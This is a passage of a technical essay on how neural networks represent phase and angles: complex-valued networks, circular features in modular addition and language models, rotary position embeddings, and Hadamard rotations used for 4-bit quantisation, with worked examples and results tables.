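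Kumar concludes that QAM signals favour magnitude, but the evidence is weak because every network scored about 0.5 on these signals, which appears to be chance level. Networks without useful information scored 0.333 on the PSK signals and 0.200 on a version of the mixed task, which suggests three PSK classes and five in total. That would leave two QAM classes, so guessing would score 0.5.

A network can depend on the phase of its input even when the phases of its hidden units are free. Rotating a hidden unit leaves the network's function unchanged because the next layer reverses the rotation, but nothing reverses a rotation of the input. When Kumar rotated the PSK signals by a fixed angle after training, the complex network's accuracy fell from 0.821 to 0.252, below chance. Training on randomly rotated signals raised it to 0.654. Gardaa and Blaser wanted the output to rotate with the input,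 so they used an activation of the form g(|z|)z and left out biases, which would stay fixed while everything else rotated.

### A gap of 23 points that mostly disappeared

Kumar compared complex and real networks on recorded radio signals from RadioML, a standard collection, using three kinds of phase-shift keying (PSK). The complex network reached 72.9% accuracy and the best real network reached 50.0%, a gap of 22.94 percentage points. Such a large gap might seem to show that complex networks represent phase better.

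Kumar tried 16 combinations of training settings, chose the one that worked best for the complex-valued network, and trained the real-valued networks with it. When each kind of network used its own best combination from the 16, the real-valued network reached 70.5% and the gap between it and the complex-valued network shrank to 2.46 points.

The shared settings included a high learning rate of 0.024. In the real-valued networks, the first step of AdamW (Adam with weight decay) made the gradients in the output layer very large, and three of nine runs never recovered. These runs ended up giving all three classes the same probability, with almost no gradient left. On synthetic signals, cutting the learning rate to a tenth of its value reduced the failures from four in nine to none. The original gap therefore shows that the complex-valued network tolerated a bad learning rate, which is useful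 but has little to do with phase. With the settings that were best for a modReLU network, the real-valued network was 2.58 points more accurate than the complex-valued one.

### What researchers have found inside complex networks

Very little interpretability research deals with complex networks, and most of it doesn't look for features in hidden representations. *DeepCSHAP* (2024) adapts Shapley values, which divide a network's output among its inputs. *CVKAN* (2025) plots the functions that Kolmogorov-Arnold networks learn on every connection, and scores each connection by the standard deviation of its complex values. Rotating all the values by the same angle doesn't change this score, so it would remain valid where phases are arbitrary. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Networks Using Complex Lehmer Transform* (2025) still lists interpretation among the unsolved problems of complex networks.

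The most detailed study of phase in a language model comes from Yıldırım and Yücedağ (2026), in *Language as a Wave Phenomenon*. Their network, PRISM, represents each token by a complex vector. In place of attention, its layers apply a Fourier transform along the text, multiply each frequency by a learned complex number, and transform back. They trained one version to translate German into English and asked whether related words have related phases. For the embeddings a and b of two words, they measured

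R = |Σₖ |aₖ||bₖ|·e^(iΔₖ)| / Σₖ |aₖ||bₖ|,

where Δₖ is the phase of aₖ minus the phase of bₖ. R is 1 if all the differences are equal and close to 0 if they are random. The measure compares the same coordinate of two words, so any free phase of that coordinate cancels. These are the results for 107 pairs of German words:

| Word pairs | Mean R | Standard deviation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
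| Synonyms | 0.197 | 0.096 | 0.172 to 0.227 |
| Antonyms | 0.133 | 0.064 | 0.114 to 0.155 |
| Unrelated words | 0.071 | 0.029 | 0.059 to 0.082 |

Synonyms and unrelated words differ by about 1.8 standard deviations (averaging the two groups' variances), and antonyms and unrelated words by about 1.2. But even synonyms are much closer to random phases than to perfect agreement. With 500 equally weighted coordinates, random phases would give an average R of about 0.04, not 0.

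The result is also probably not specific to phase. When Yıldırım and Yücedağ left out the absolute value, the average for antonyms fell only from 0.133 to 0.125. The phase differences must therefore be centred near zero, and an ordinary dot product of the real and imaginary parts would give much the same similarity. Real-valued word vectors also place related words, including antonyms, near each other.

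In a second experiment, one layer gave words with several meanings larger "phase rotations" than unambiguous words. This measure is the angle between a token's whole vector before and after the layer, and it can be large even when no phase changes. For example, if a layer turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), the angle is 90 degrees, although both vectors contain only non-negative real numbers.

### Scrambling phases and magnitudes

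Yıldırım and Yücedağ then trained models to fill in missing words in Wikipedia articles and altered the learned Fourier filters. Keeping only the filters' phases made the models 1.4 to 1.5 times worse, while keeping only their magnitudes made them more than 150 times worse. This may mostly show that the models need to know where words are, because phase controls shifts in position in any Fourier filter. For example, a filter that moves every token one position along has magnitude 1 at every frequency, so keeping only the magnitudes turns it into a filter that does nothing. The same is true of a convolution in a real-valued network.

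Altering the representations themselves is a more relevant test. In a version of PRISM with CReLU, scrambling the phases in one layer made the model 72 to 205 times worse, compared with 1.1 times for scrambling the magnitudes. Some of this difference would appear in any complex vector. Shuffling the magnitudes of a long vector with Gaussian real and imaginary parts leaves it with a cosine similarity of about 0.79 to the original, while randomising its phases reduces the similarity to about 0. The nearest equivalent to phase in a real-valued network is sign, and flipping signs at random would probably do great damage too. Testing this on a real-valued network of the same design would show how much of the effect is due to complex numbers.

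Yıldırım and Yücedağ say that magnitude may still matter in other parts of the model, and that they have not worked out the algorithm the model uses.

Their standard model uses modReLU, but an analyst still can't rotate its phases freely. After each Fourier filter, the model multiplies the real and imaginary parts by separate gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the input. If the gates are 1 and 0, the value 5 stays 5 but 5i becomes 0. An analyst can rotate the values by quarter turns, swapping the gates each time, but other rotations change the function, so checking the activation function alone isn't enough.

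On its own, PRISM had a lower perplexity with CReLU and ordinary LayerNorm (5.80) than with modReLU (6.06), while a similar real-valued network had a perplexity of 6.15. When combined with a small transformer, PRISM did better with modReLU (4.94) than with CReLU (5.46).

The CReLU version also gives some evidence that training uses the real and imaginary axes. CReLU outputs zero when the real and imaginary parts of its input are both negative, which would happen a quarter of the time if phases were spread evenly. In every layer, at least three quarters of the coordinates had both parts negative on more than 40% of inputs, and in the second layer most did on 60–80% of inputs. An analyst of this network has good reason to treat the two parts as separate neurons, although nobody has yet checked whether they respond to anything recognisable.

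### Does Adam fix the phase during training?

Even if an activation function treats all phases alike, the optimiser may not. The optimisers in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, treat a complex weight as a pair of real numbers, according to its documentation, *Complex Numbers* (2025). Adam therefore scales the two parts separately, so a gradient of 3 + i gives a first step proportional to 1 + i, which changes the phase from about 18 to 45 degrees. Only rotating the phases by a multiple of 90 degrees leaves Adam's behaviour unchanged.

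Implementations of Adam differ in whether they scale the real and imaginary parts of a gradient together or separately. *Parametric Matrix Models for Emulation in Nuclear and Many-Body Physics* (2026) uses a version that averages |g|², the squared magnitude of the gradient, so both parts share one scale. For a gradient of 3 + i, the first step is then proportional to 0.95 + 0.32i, which has the same direction as the gradient, and rotating a weight in the complex plane rotates its updates by the same angle. *Coupled by Design* (2026) deliberately tracks the two parts separately. In Optax, an optimisation library, splitting them is optional.

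PyTorch's Adam could therefore give a modReLU network preferred phases that the network's function doesn't require, much as it produces outlier channels in the residual stream. The effect may be small in a simple feed-forward network, where each unit's phase involves only the weights into and out of one layer. In Elhage and colleagues' rotation experiment, outliers nearly disappeared when each layer had its own axes. Preferred phases would be more likely in a complex-valued residual stream, which many layers share.

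No experiment seems to have tested this. One could train the same modReLU network with both versions of Adam, starting from weights with evenly spread phases, and check whether the trained units' phases cluster at particular angles. If the scale is shared and nothing else in the network fixes a phase, they should not cluster.

Rounding can shift phases too. For example, rounding 0.6 + 0.8i to whole numbers gives 1 + i, which changes the phase from 53 to 45 degrees. Yıldırım and Yücedağ trained their translation models in 32-bit precision because they expected 16-bit arithmetic to lose phase information. Coarser formats are still hard to try, since PyTorch doesn't fully support quantisation for complex numbers.

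## Real-valued networks that represent angles

A real-valued network can represent phase too, because any two of its dimensions can hold the cosine and sine of an angle. Real weights, unlike complex ones, don't show which dimensions form a pair, so an analyst has to find them. The best-understood example is modular addition, in which numbers start again from 0 when they reach a fixed modulus, like hours on a clock. Modulo 12, for instance, 5 + 9 = 2.

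### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorised these pairs and only much later began to answer the others correctly, a delay that researchers call grokking.

The trained network's embeddings place each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a lies at the angle 2πka/113, and its coordinates are the cosine and sine of that angle. The network adds two numbers by adding their angles α and β:

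cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

Multiplying two complex numbers of magnitude 1 is the same calculation. With modulus 12 and frequency 1, each step around the circle is 30 degrees. The number 5 lies at 150 degrees, with coordinates (−0.87, 0.5), and 9 lies at 270 degrees, with coordinates (0, −1). The formulas give (0.5, 0.87), which lies at 60 degrees, the position of 2.

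The network then scores each possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest for the correct sum. With one circle, the correct answer leads only narrowly. In the example, the correct answer, 2, gets a score of 1, while its neighbors, 1 and 3, get 0.87. On a circle with frequency 5, where each step is 150 degrees, the neighbors get −0.87 instead. Adding the scores from both circles gives 2 for the correct answer and at most 1 for any other. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies.

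They checked this account by removing parts of the computation. Ten directions in the space of neuron activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, should carry the answer. Keeping only these ten directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than guessing (4.73). Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output clearly hurt performance, but removing any other frequency did not.

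The neurons follow the frequencies as well. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic function of sines and cosines at a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation. But many neurons share a frequency, and no single neuron computes the sum. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe a typical neuron by two phases, s and t. Writing w for 2πk divided by the modulus, its input is

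cos(wa − s) + cos(wb − t),

and its weight to answer c is proportional to cos(wc − s − t). To see why this works, suppose that the activation function squares its input. The square contains the term

2cos(wa − s)cos(wb − t) = cos(w(a + b) − s − t) + cos(w(a − b) − s + t).

If the neurons' phases are evenly spread, multiplying by the output weights and averaging over the neurons cancels every term except a multiple of cos(w(a + b − c)), the score the network needs. The quadratic fits suggest that ReLU plays a similar role to squaring here, even though it isn't a square.

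*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) found the same relation between phases in ReLU networks whose input weights looked more like square waves than cosines. Some of these networks had trained on so many wrong labels that their accuracy was only 0.40%. The researchers built idealised networks using the phases from these trained networks and a wave shape they supplied themselves. The idealised networks reached 95.8% accuracy, though not all of that accuracy comes from the trained networks.

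### A plane and a frequency

Nanda and colleagues' network has no normalisation, so any invertible change of coordinates in its residual stream leaves its function unchanged. Such a change can turn a circle into an ellipse and move it to a different plane, but the representation still goes around k times as the input runs through all 113 numbers. An analyst can therefore rely on the existence of a plane with a frequency, but not on any particular direction within it.

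Single directions can also be misleading. With modulus 12 and frequency 1, the cosine is positive for 10, 11, 0, 1 and 2, and the sine is positive for 1 to 5. Other directions in the plane pick out other runs of numbers. An analyst who labels the directions one at a time would find polysemantic features and could miss that the numbers lie on a circle.

Two networks can solve the task equally well using circles with different frequencies. For example, multiplying every number by 5 preserves addition modulo 12, because 5a + 5b = 5(a + b), and turns a circle with frequency 1 into one with frequency 5. When the modulus is prime, relabelling the numbers by multiplication can turn any nonzero frequency into any other.

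Later research also found that networks use the circles in different ways. According to McCracken and colleagues, Zhong and co-workers (2023) called the method above the "clock" and found another, the "pizza", which averages the two points instead of adding their angles. For 5 and 9, the average is (−0.43, −0.25), at 210 degrees, the position of 7. Doubling this angle gives 60 degrees again, the position of 2. This average is only half as long as the original vectors, and for opposite numbers such as 3 and 9 the average is zero, so the network needs other circles for those pairs. Some networks use both methods.

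A network's outputs can fit the clock algorithm's formula well even if the network uses the pizza algorithm. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), the clock's cosines explained 81% of the variance in artificial pizza outputs. A better test measures the fraction of the variation in the correct answer's score that remains when a − b is held fixed, because that score depends on a − b in the pizza but not in the clock. Zhong and co-workers had reported 0.85 for a clock network and 0.17 for a pizza network. The networks in the 2026 paper, trained with several learning rules, all had values between 0.976 and 0.990.

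McCracken and colleagues argue that both methods are versions of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. With modulus 12, a circle with frequency 3 puts 2, 6 and 10 at the same point, so it shows only the remainder after division by 4. A circle with frequency 4 shows the remainder after division by 3. For 5 + 9, both remainders are 2, and the only number below 12 with those remainders is 2. With a prime modulus, each circle puts every number at a different point, but some of those points can be close together. Several circles can still narrow the answer down to one. In multilayer perceptrons and transformers with learned embeddings, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

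### Days and months in language models

Networks trained only on modular addition might be a special case. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) looks for similar structure in language models. The paper calls a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. For example, the two coordinates of a point on a circle, unlike latitude and longitude, cannot vary independently because each restricts the other.

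They searched with sparse autoencoders, which add up single directions with non-negative weights and are penalized for using many at once. An autoencoder could cover a circle with four directions, two perpendicular ones and their opposites, but most points would then need two active directions. If it learns more directions, it can use just one at a time. Seven directions are enough to reconstruct seven weekdays exactly. If the angle varies continuously and the circle has radius 1, using one of n evenly spaced directions to reconstruct a point midway between two of them gives an error of sin(180°/n), which is 0.31 for ten directions and 0.16 for 20. A larger autoencoder can divide the same circle into smaller arcs, so the number of features found depends partly on the autoencoder's size. Shi and colleagues note that an autoencoder can split a feature this way and still score well on common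 evaluations.

The angles between the learned directions preserve some of the lost structure. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart, so their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.62. Engels and colleagues grouped similar directions and examined what they could reconstruct from each group. They found circles for days and months in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

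They then asked models questions such as which day is two days from Monday:

| Model | Correct on days (of 49) | Correct on months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model calculates with it. In the other two models, Engels and colleagues moved the point on the circle from one day or month to another and replaced the rest of that token's vector with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole vector from a prompt about the other day or month. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the angle largely determined which day the model predicted.

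The plane found by the autoencoder also worked in these experiments. In layer 8 of Mistral, changing a day's position within this plane put the new answer's score 2.01 above the old answer's, compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted directly to the task. When the same two planes were applied to layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still gave a lead of 2.32, while the fitted plane had almost no effect.

These experiments show that the models read the day from the circle, but not that they add angles. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites a study by Feucht and co-workers which found that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition for cyclic concepts. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) likewise describes decimal machinery in Llama-3.1-8B that handles many forms of addition. If a model read "Monday" from the circle, converted it to a number and added in base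 10, moving the point on the circle would still change the answer as Engels and colleagues observed.

It is also unclear whether points between two days on the circle represent anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, which suggests that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving a day's representation halfway towards its neighbour changed the hour that the model predicted for an event by less than 0.02 hours, while a step of the same length in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

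Gupta and colleagues also moved the representation around the circle at a steady speed in an early layer. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days, as if the model had seven separate states. In ordinary text, the context mostly shifted all seven days together instead of moving one towards another. They caution that days may be unusually discrete, and say they don't fully understand what makes a region insensitive to small changes. Still, an autoencoder's seven directions may describe the states well here, and they mainly leave out the order of the days.

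### A character count on a curve

A count with many possible values is a better test of continuity. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model must track the number of characters in the current line, although it receives tokens of varying length.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream representations for each value of this count from 1 to 150, and the averages formed a twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, even though the averages do not lie along one direction. Replacing the part of the representation in these six dimensions with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. Removing the six dimensions raised the loss substantially only where the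 next token was a line break.

The curve makes it easier to compare the count with the line width, which has a similar curve. If the count and width were each a single number, an attention head could only multiply them, and the product would have no peak where the two are nearly equal. With more dimensions, a head can rotate one curve relative to the other. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between matching counts and widths was at most about 0.25. After one head applied its query and key matrices, the similarity was nearly 1 when the count was slightly below the width, so the head responds as the end of the line approaches. Other heads use different offsets, and together they estimate how many characters remain.

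A sparse dictionary similar to an autoencoder represented the character count with ten features, each active over a range of counts. Usually two were active at once, and together they closely reconstructed the curve, with slight kinks near the learned directions. Gurnee and colleagues treat the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same representation. The features helped them find the mechanism, but the rotation is much simpler to describe using the curve than as a large set of interactions between features. But they had to know which quantity to look for before they could draw the curve.

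### Rotary position embeddings

In the examples so far, training created the planes. In many current language models, rotary position embeddings (RoPE) also build planes into the attention heads to encode how far apart two tokens are. RoPE divides the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and, at position m, rotates pair j by the angle mθⱼ, where the frequency θⱼ is different for each pair. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) writes this rotation as multiplying complex numbers, one for each pair.

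When a head compares a query with a key, only the difference between their rotations matters. Let R(Δ) be the rotation of all the pairs for two tokens Δ positions apart. The score is

qᵀR(Δ)k.

Without RoPE, one can multiply the queries by any invertible matrix M and the keys by M⁻ᵀ without changing the score. With RoPE, the new score is

qᵀMᵀR(Δ)M⁻ᵀk.

The new score equals the old score for every query and key only if MᵀR(Δ) = R(Δ)Mᵀ. Transposing both sides shows that M must commute with the rotation R(Δ) for every distance Δ. *MeRoTune* (Faroz, 2026) works out which matrices do.

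If we divide M into 2×2 blocks, a block that maps a pair to itself must commute with that pair's rotation, cos θ·I + sin θ·J, where J is a quarter turn. Since sin θ isn't zero, the block must commute with J, so it rotates and scales the pair, just like multiplication by a complex weight.

A block N that maps pair l to a different pair j has to satisfy N·R(θₗ) = R(θⱼ)·N, where each R now turns a single pair. If we treat a pair as a complex number z, every real 2×2 matrix has the form z ↦ pz + qz̄ for some complex numbers p and q. The condition becomes

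p·e^(iθₗ) = p·e^(iθⱼ) and q·e^(−iθₗ) = q·e^(iθⱼ).

The two frequencies are different and don't add up to a full turn, so p and q must both be zero. M therefore can't mix pairs. In a head with 128 coordinates, this reduces M's free parameters from 16,384 to 128.

Under RoPE, stretching one axis of a pair can change attention scores even when queries and keys are scaled inversely. For example, if q = (1, 0) and k = (0, 1), doubling the first coordinate of every query and halving that of every key leaves the score at distance zero at 0. But at a distance where RoPE turns the key by 90 degrees, the score changes from −1 to −2. *FPTQuant* (2025) notes that reflections within a pair don't preserve scores either, because they don't commute with rotations.

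| Part of an attention head | Changes of coordinates that survive |
|---|---|
| Queries and keys without RoPE | Any invertible matrix |
| Queries and keys with RoPE, distinct frequencies | A rotation and a positive rescaling inside each pair |
| Pairs that share a frequency | Any invertible complex matrix acting on those pairs |
| Query and key coordinates that RoPE leaves unrotated | Any invertible matrix acting on those coordinates |
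| Values | Any invertible matrix |

The third row comes from *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026), which derives the same symmetry independently. If the frequencies are distinct, an analyst can identify every pair by how fast it turns, so the pairs are privileged and have a fixed order, which ReLU neurons lack. The two axes inside a pair mean nothing individually. In common implementations, the two coordinates of a pair aren't adjacent; in a 128-dimensional head, for example, coordinate 0 is paired with coordinate 64.

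Because each pair can have its own scale, the length of a key and the angle between two keys are also arbitrary. For example, the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0), where the first two coordinates form one pair and the last two form another, have a cosine similarity of 0. If we triple the first pair in every key and divide it by three in every query, the attention scores don't change, but the cosine similarity rises to 0.8. Yao and colleagues point out that KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys based on their cosine similarity, could therefore discard different tokens in two models that compute the same function. They propose instead comparing keys by how much replacing one with the other would change the attention scores, averaged over actual queries.

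*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes a similar problem with gradients. Multiplying a head's query weights by a constant and dividing its key weights by the same constant leaves the function unchanged. But it also divides the query gradients by that constant and multiplies the key gradients by it, which can change how heads rank by gradient size.

### Large values in slow pairs

Trained models use the pairs very unevenly. *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (Jonasson, 2025) found that the largest query and key values in Phi-1, a small language model, lie mostly in a few slowly turning pairs, across many heads and layers. DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Llama-2-7B showed similar patterns.

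The sizes of the queries and keys are partly arbitrary, since one can shrink a pair in the keys and enlarge it in the queries by the same factor. This leaves the product of their lengths unchanged. The angle between them also stays the same under a change of coordinates, because both turn together. These two quantities determine how much a pair adds to the attention score at each distance. Jonasson's analysis uses them, so its account of what the pairs do doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

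Most of the large values were in pairs that don't complete a full turn within the model's context length, the longest text it can process. Phi-1 handles 2,048 tokens and has 16 rotating pairs per head. Over the full context, pair 10 (counting from 0) makes slightly more than one turn, and pair 11 makes a little over half a turn. The largest values rose sharply from pair 10 to pair 11.

Jonasson examined one head in detail. Its largest pair, pair 12, lowered the scores of nearly all tokens, most strongly at intermediate distances. Its contribution was almost constant over the nearest 50 tokens, so it barely affected how the head divided its attention among them. Further away, the faster pairs sometimes realigned and would have drawn attention to distant tokens, but pair 12 kept those tokens' scores low. The keys of two tokens, the end-of-text marker and the first line break, pointed the other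 way in this pair. This raised their scores and made them attention sinks.

A slow pair can therefore have large values because they serve a purpose in attention, unlike an outlier channel whose position results from Adam. But Jonasson analyzed only one head in detail, using average queries and keys, so other heads may use their slow pairs differently. *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) also found that heads use the coordinates unevenly, and suggests that they may make little use of some coordinates when retrieving information from far away.

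## Rotating a language model before rounding it to four bits

Large values in a few coordinates also make a language model harder to compress. Models usually store each number in 16 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits, a form of quantisation, cuts memory to roughly a quarter and can speed up computation. Because the rounding error depends on the axes, engineers can reduce it by rotating a model before they round it. The rotation doesn't change the function the unrounded model computes, but it gives every coordinate of the residual stream a new meaning.

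### Rounding four numbers

A common way to round a vector x to b bits sets the spacing of the grid by the largest entry:

s = max|xᵢ| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

x̂ᵢ = s · round(xᵢ/s)

The computer stores each entry xᵢ of the vector as the integer round(xᵢ/s), along with one scale s for the whole vector. With 4 bits, these integers run from −7 to 7.

Rounding x = (8, 0.3, −0.4, 0.2) to four bits gives (8, 0, 0, 0). The scale is 8/7, or about 1.14, so any entry with magnitude below about 0.57 becomes 0.

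Now suppose we first rotate x with a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same absolute value. The 4-by-4 version, which is its own inverse, is ½ times the matrix with rows (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1).

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Rotate | (4.05, 3.55, 4.25, 4.15) |
| Divide by the new scale, 0.61, and round | (7, 6, 7, 7) |
| Multiply by the scale | (4.25, 3.64, 4.25, 4.25) |
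| Rotate back | (8.20, 0.30, −0.30, 0.30) |

The small entries reappear, and the length of the error falls from 0.54 to 0.24. The rotation about halves the largest entry, so the grid is almost twice as fine.

The same matrix can also increase the rounding error. It turns (4.05, 3.55, 4.25, 4.15) into (8, 0.3, −0.4, 0.2), which more than doubles the error. Engineers often flip the signs of randomly chosen coordinates before applying the matrix, which makes such a bad match between vector and matrix very unlikely in a space with thousands of dimensions.

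Jokar (2026), in *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, measures the problem by the ratio of a vector's largest absolute entry to its root mean square. On a fine grid with spacing s, rounding errors are spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2, so their mean square is s²/12. With a fixed number of bits, s is proportional to the largest entry, so doubling the ratio quadruples the squared error relative to the vector's mean square. If a vector has 4,096 entries and only one is nonzero, the ratio is 64. After a Hadamard rotation with random signs, the expected ratio is at most √(2 ln 8192), about 4.2, whatever the original vector was.

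### Keeping the outliers in 16 bits

Before rotations became common, engineers handled outlier channels separately. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) rounded models to 8 bits, using whole numbers from −127 to 127. With one scale per matrix, the perplexity of a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 12.45 to 19.08. With a separate scale for each token and each column of weights, it still rose to 16.48, because the same few channels are large for almost every token and so inflate almost every scale.

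A separate scale for each channel would solve this, but it doesn't suit the hardware. A layer computes sums of the form Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ. If all the xⱼ share one scale, the computer can add up products of whole numbers and multiply by the scale once at the end. With a different scale for each channel, it would have to rescale every product before adding it.

Dettmers and colleagues instead took out every channel containing a value of at least 6 and multiplied those channels in 16 bits. In models with up to 13 billion parameters, this affected at most seven channels. More than 99.9% of values stayed in 8 bits, and the perplexity of the 13-billion-parameter model returned to 12.45. Setting the outlier channels to zero raised perplexity by 600–1000%, while doing the same to an equal number of random channels raised it by about 0.1%.

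This method needs a second, slower path for the outliers. SmoothQuant, a later method, avoids the extra path by dividing the large channels by constants and multiplying the matching weights by the same constants. But *DFRot* (2024) points out that this only moves the outliers from the activations to the weights. According to the same paper, QuIP was the first to use random rotations to make weights easier to round, and QuIP# replaced them with faster Hadamard matrices.

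### Folding a rotation into the weights

Rotating every vector and then rotating it back would take extra computation. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, showed how to avoid this for the residual stream. They first multiply the normalisation gains into the matrices that read from the stream, so that the stream can rotate freely. They then choose a rotation R and change the weights once, before the model runs:

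| Part of the model | Original | Rotated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | E | RE |
| Matrices that read from the stream, including the output layer | W | WRᵀ |
| Matrices that write to the stream | W | RW |
| Biases that add to the stream | b | Rb |

Every reading matrix undoes the rotation, because WRᵀRh = Wh, so the copy computes the same function with no extra operations. The method also works for models with LayerNorm, because subtracting the average is a linear step that an engineer can multiply into the preceding matrices.

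SliceGPT uses this freedom to shrink models rather than round them. It rotates the stream onto its principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the data vary along them, and deletes those along which the data vary least. Llama-2 70B kept 99% of its performance on standard tasks with up to 25% of its parameters removed.

Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, applied the idea to rounding. They rotate the residual stream with a random-sign Hadamard matrix, but this doesn't remove outliers that arise inside the layers, so they add further rotations there:

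- In each MLP layer, the model applies a Hadamard matrix to the neurons' outputs while it runs. The next weight matrix contains the inverse. The rotation has to come after the activation function, which doesn't commute with it.
- In each attention head, one rotation of the value vectors fits entirely into the neighbouring weights. A second rotation, across heads, partly runs with the model.
- The model rotates queries and keys after it has applied RoPE. A Hadamard matrix mixes RoPE's pairs, so it can't be folded into the query and key weights. Rotating both vectors leaves their inner products unchanged.

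The rotations that run with the model are cheap, because a fast algorithm applies a d-by-d Hadamard matrix in about d·log₂d steps instead of d². QuaRot then rounds the weights, the activations and the stored keys and values to 4 bits. For the weights it uses GPTQ, a method that rounds a matrix column by column and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate for the error. The accuracies below are averages over six benchmarks:

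| Llama-2 model | Perplexity, 16 bits | Perplexity, 4 bits | Accuracy, 16 bits | Accuracy, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 5.47 | 6.10 | 69.8% | 65.6% |
| 13B | 4.88 | 5.40 | 72.6% | 69.8% |
| 70B | 3.32 | 3.79 | 77.1% | 76.0% |

When both methods rounded each weight to the nearest grid point instead of using GPTQ, perplexity on the 7B model was 83.12 for SmoothQuant and 8.37 for QuaRot, so most of the improvement comes from the rotations. In tests on a single layer of the 70B model, QuaRot processed prompts up to 3.33 times as fast as the 16-bit version and used up to 3.89 times less memory when generating text.

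### Not all rotations round equally well

Before rounding, every rotated copy of the model computes the same function. Rounding makes the copies differ because each copy's rounding grid lies along different directions of the original stream. In *SpinQuant*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried 100 random rotations of Llama-2 7B and rounded its weights and activations to 4 bits. The best copy was 13 percentage points more accurate than the worst. When the rotations were random Hadamard matrices, accuracy still varied by as much as 6 points.

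SpinQuant trains the rotations of the residual stream and the value vectors to minimise the loss of the rounded model, while keeping the model's weights fixed. The training uses 100 steps and 800 text samples. With weights, activations and stored keys and values all in 4 bits, Llama-2 7B reached an average accuracy of 64.0%, compared with 66.9% before rounding.

Excess kurtosis can't explain much of this variation. It was above 197 in many layers of the original model and fell to about 0 in all of them after a random rotation, which left little for a better rotation to improve. Vlassis and colleagues suggest that such measures can fail because they describe one layer at a time, whereas rounding errors accumulate across layers. In their 760-million-parameter models, trained to the same loss, 4-bit accuracy was 59.3% with the Shampoo optimizer but 50.0% with Muon, even though Muon produced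 smaller outliers.

### Formats with a scale for every block

Newer hardware reduces the outlier problem in another way, by giving each small block of numbers its own scale. An outlier then affects only its own block. The two main 4-bit formats of this kind store each number as a sign and one of eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. They differ in their blocks and scales, and so in storage, as *Golden Ruler* (2026) sets out:

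| Format | Numbers per block | Scale | Bits per number, including the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP4 | 32 | A power of two | 4.25 |
| NVFP4 | 16 | An 8-bit floating-point number | 4.5 |

Rotation helps less on this grid because its largest values are far apart. If (8, 0.3, −0.4, 0.2) were a whole MXFP4 block, the scale would be 2 and rounding would give (8, 0, 0, 0), as before. After the Hadamard rotation, the scale would be 1 and all four entries would round to 4. Rotating (4, 4, 4, 4) back gives (8, 0, 0, 0), the same result as rounding without the rotation.

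Jokar measured the effect on real activations from TinyLlama, in groups of 128. A Hadamard rotation cut the relative squared error by a factor of about 4 on the evenly spaced 4-bit grid, but by only about 2 on the floating-point grid, where the error was smaller before rotation.

Rotating the whole stream can even make MXFP4 worse. Jokar collects these average accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scores 78.9% without rounding:

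| Method | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest rounding, no rotation | 69.3% | 74.7% |
| Nearest rounding, rotation within each block | 70.5% | 74.1% |
| Nearest rounding, QuaRot's rotation of the whole stream | 62.9% | 74.1% |
| GPTQ, no rotation | 70.6% | 75.7% |
| GPTQ, rotation within each block | 73.7% | 75.8% |

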